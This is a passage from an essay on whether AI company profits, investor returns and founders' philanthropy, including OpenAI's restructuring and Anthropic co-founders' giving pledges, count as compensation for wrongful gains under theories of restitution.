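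The promise would be legally binding, but a company that crossed the threshold would owe the money because it had signed a contract, not because it had wronged anyone. A careful company would pay the same amount as a reckless one with the same profits. Anthropic made a loss in 2025, so it would have paid nothing for that year, even though some of its shareholders had made fortunes.

From 2019, OpenAI limited its first outside investors to 100 times what they had put in, with anything above that going to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The fund's $10 million became $100 million, so such a limit wouldn't have reduced its gain. OpenAI replaced its limits on returns with ordinary shares when it restructured in October 2025.

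The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth around $130 billion. It announced an initial commitment of $25 billion for health research and for technical work on making society more resilient to AI. Later share sales can reduce the foundation's percentage, but at the valuation OpenAI is now seeking, each 1% of the company would be worth $12.5 billion.

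The OpenAI Foundation has to use its money for its charitable purposes, so it has less freedom than someone giving a gift. However, it presents its spending as spreading the benefits of AI, not as compensation for a wrong. Its work on resilience could repair or prevent harm from OpenAI's models, but the foundation also depends on the value of OpenAI's shares. Other investors own most of the company, and the foundation's spending doesn't pay anything they might owe.

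In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. Amodei argued that wealthy people have an obligation to help with the economic problems that AI may cause. He therefore treats giving as a duty, but one that comes from being rich, as it might on a luck egalitarian view, rather than from having gained from a wrong.

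A founder who pledged 80% of their wealth to charity could give away much more than they owed to victims and still not pay that debt. Suppose a founder's shares are worth $10 billion, and $3 billion of that came from skipped precautions. Giving $8 billion to malaria charities would save many lives, but on Butt's view it wouldn't compensate anyone the company had injured. Parr would find the choice of charity easier to defend. In any case, a founder who had helped decide to skip the precautions would be a wrongdoer, and might owe the victims more than $3 billion.

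Some early investors in Anthropic were funding AI safety long before they could have profited from the company. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led its $124 million funding round in 2021 and has funded safety research for many years. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested early. According to press reports in 2025, Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who run their philanthropy together, had moved an Anthropic stake worth about $500 million into a nonprofit. All three have treated their giving as philanthropy, and it can hardly have started as a way to return gains from Anthropic, since they were giving before they had any.

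An investor who puts shares into a nonprofit no longer holds the gain, but part of that gain may still turn out to be wrongful. The nonprofit would then hold that part without having paid for it. If injured people had a claim to it, they could ask the nonprofit for it, much as John could ask Susan for the car that Bill gave her.
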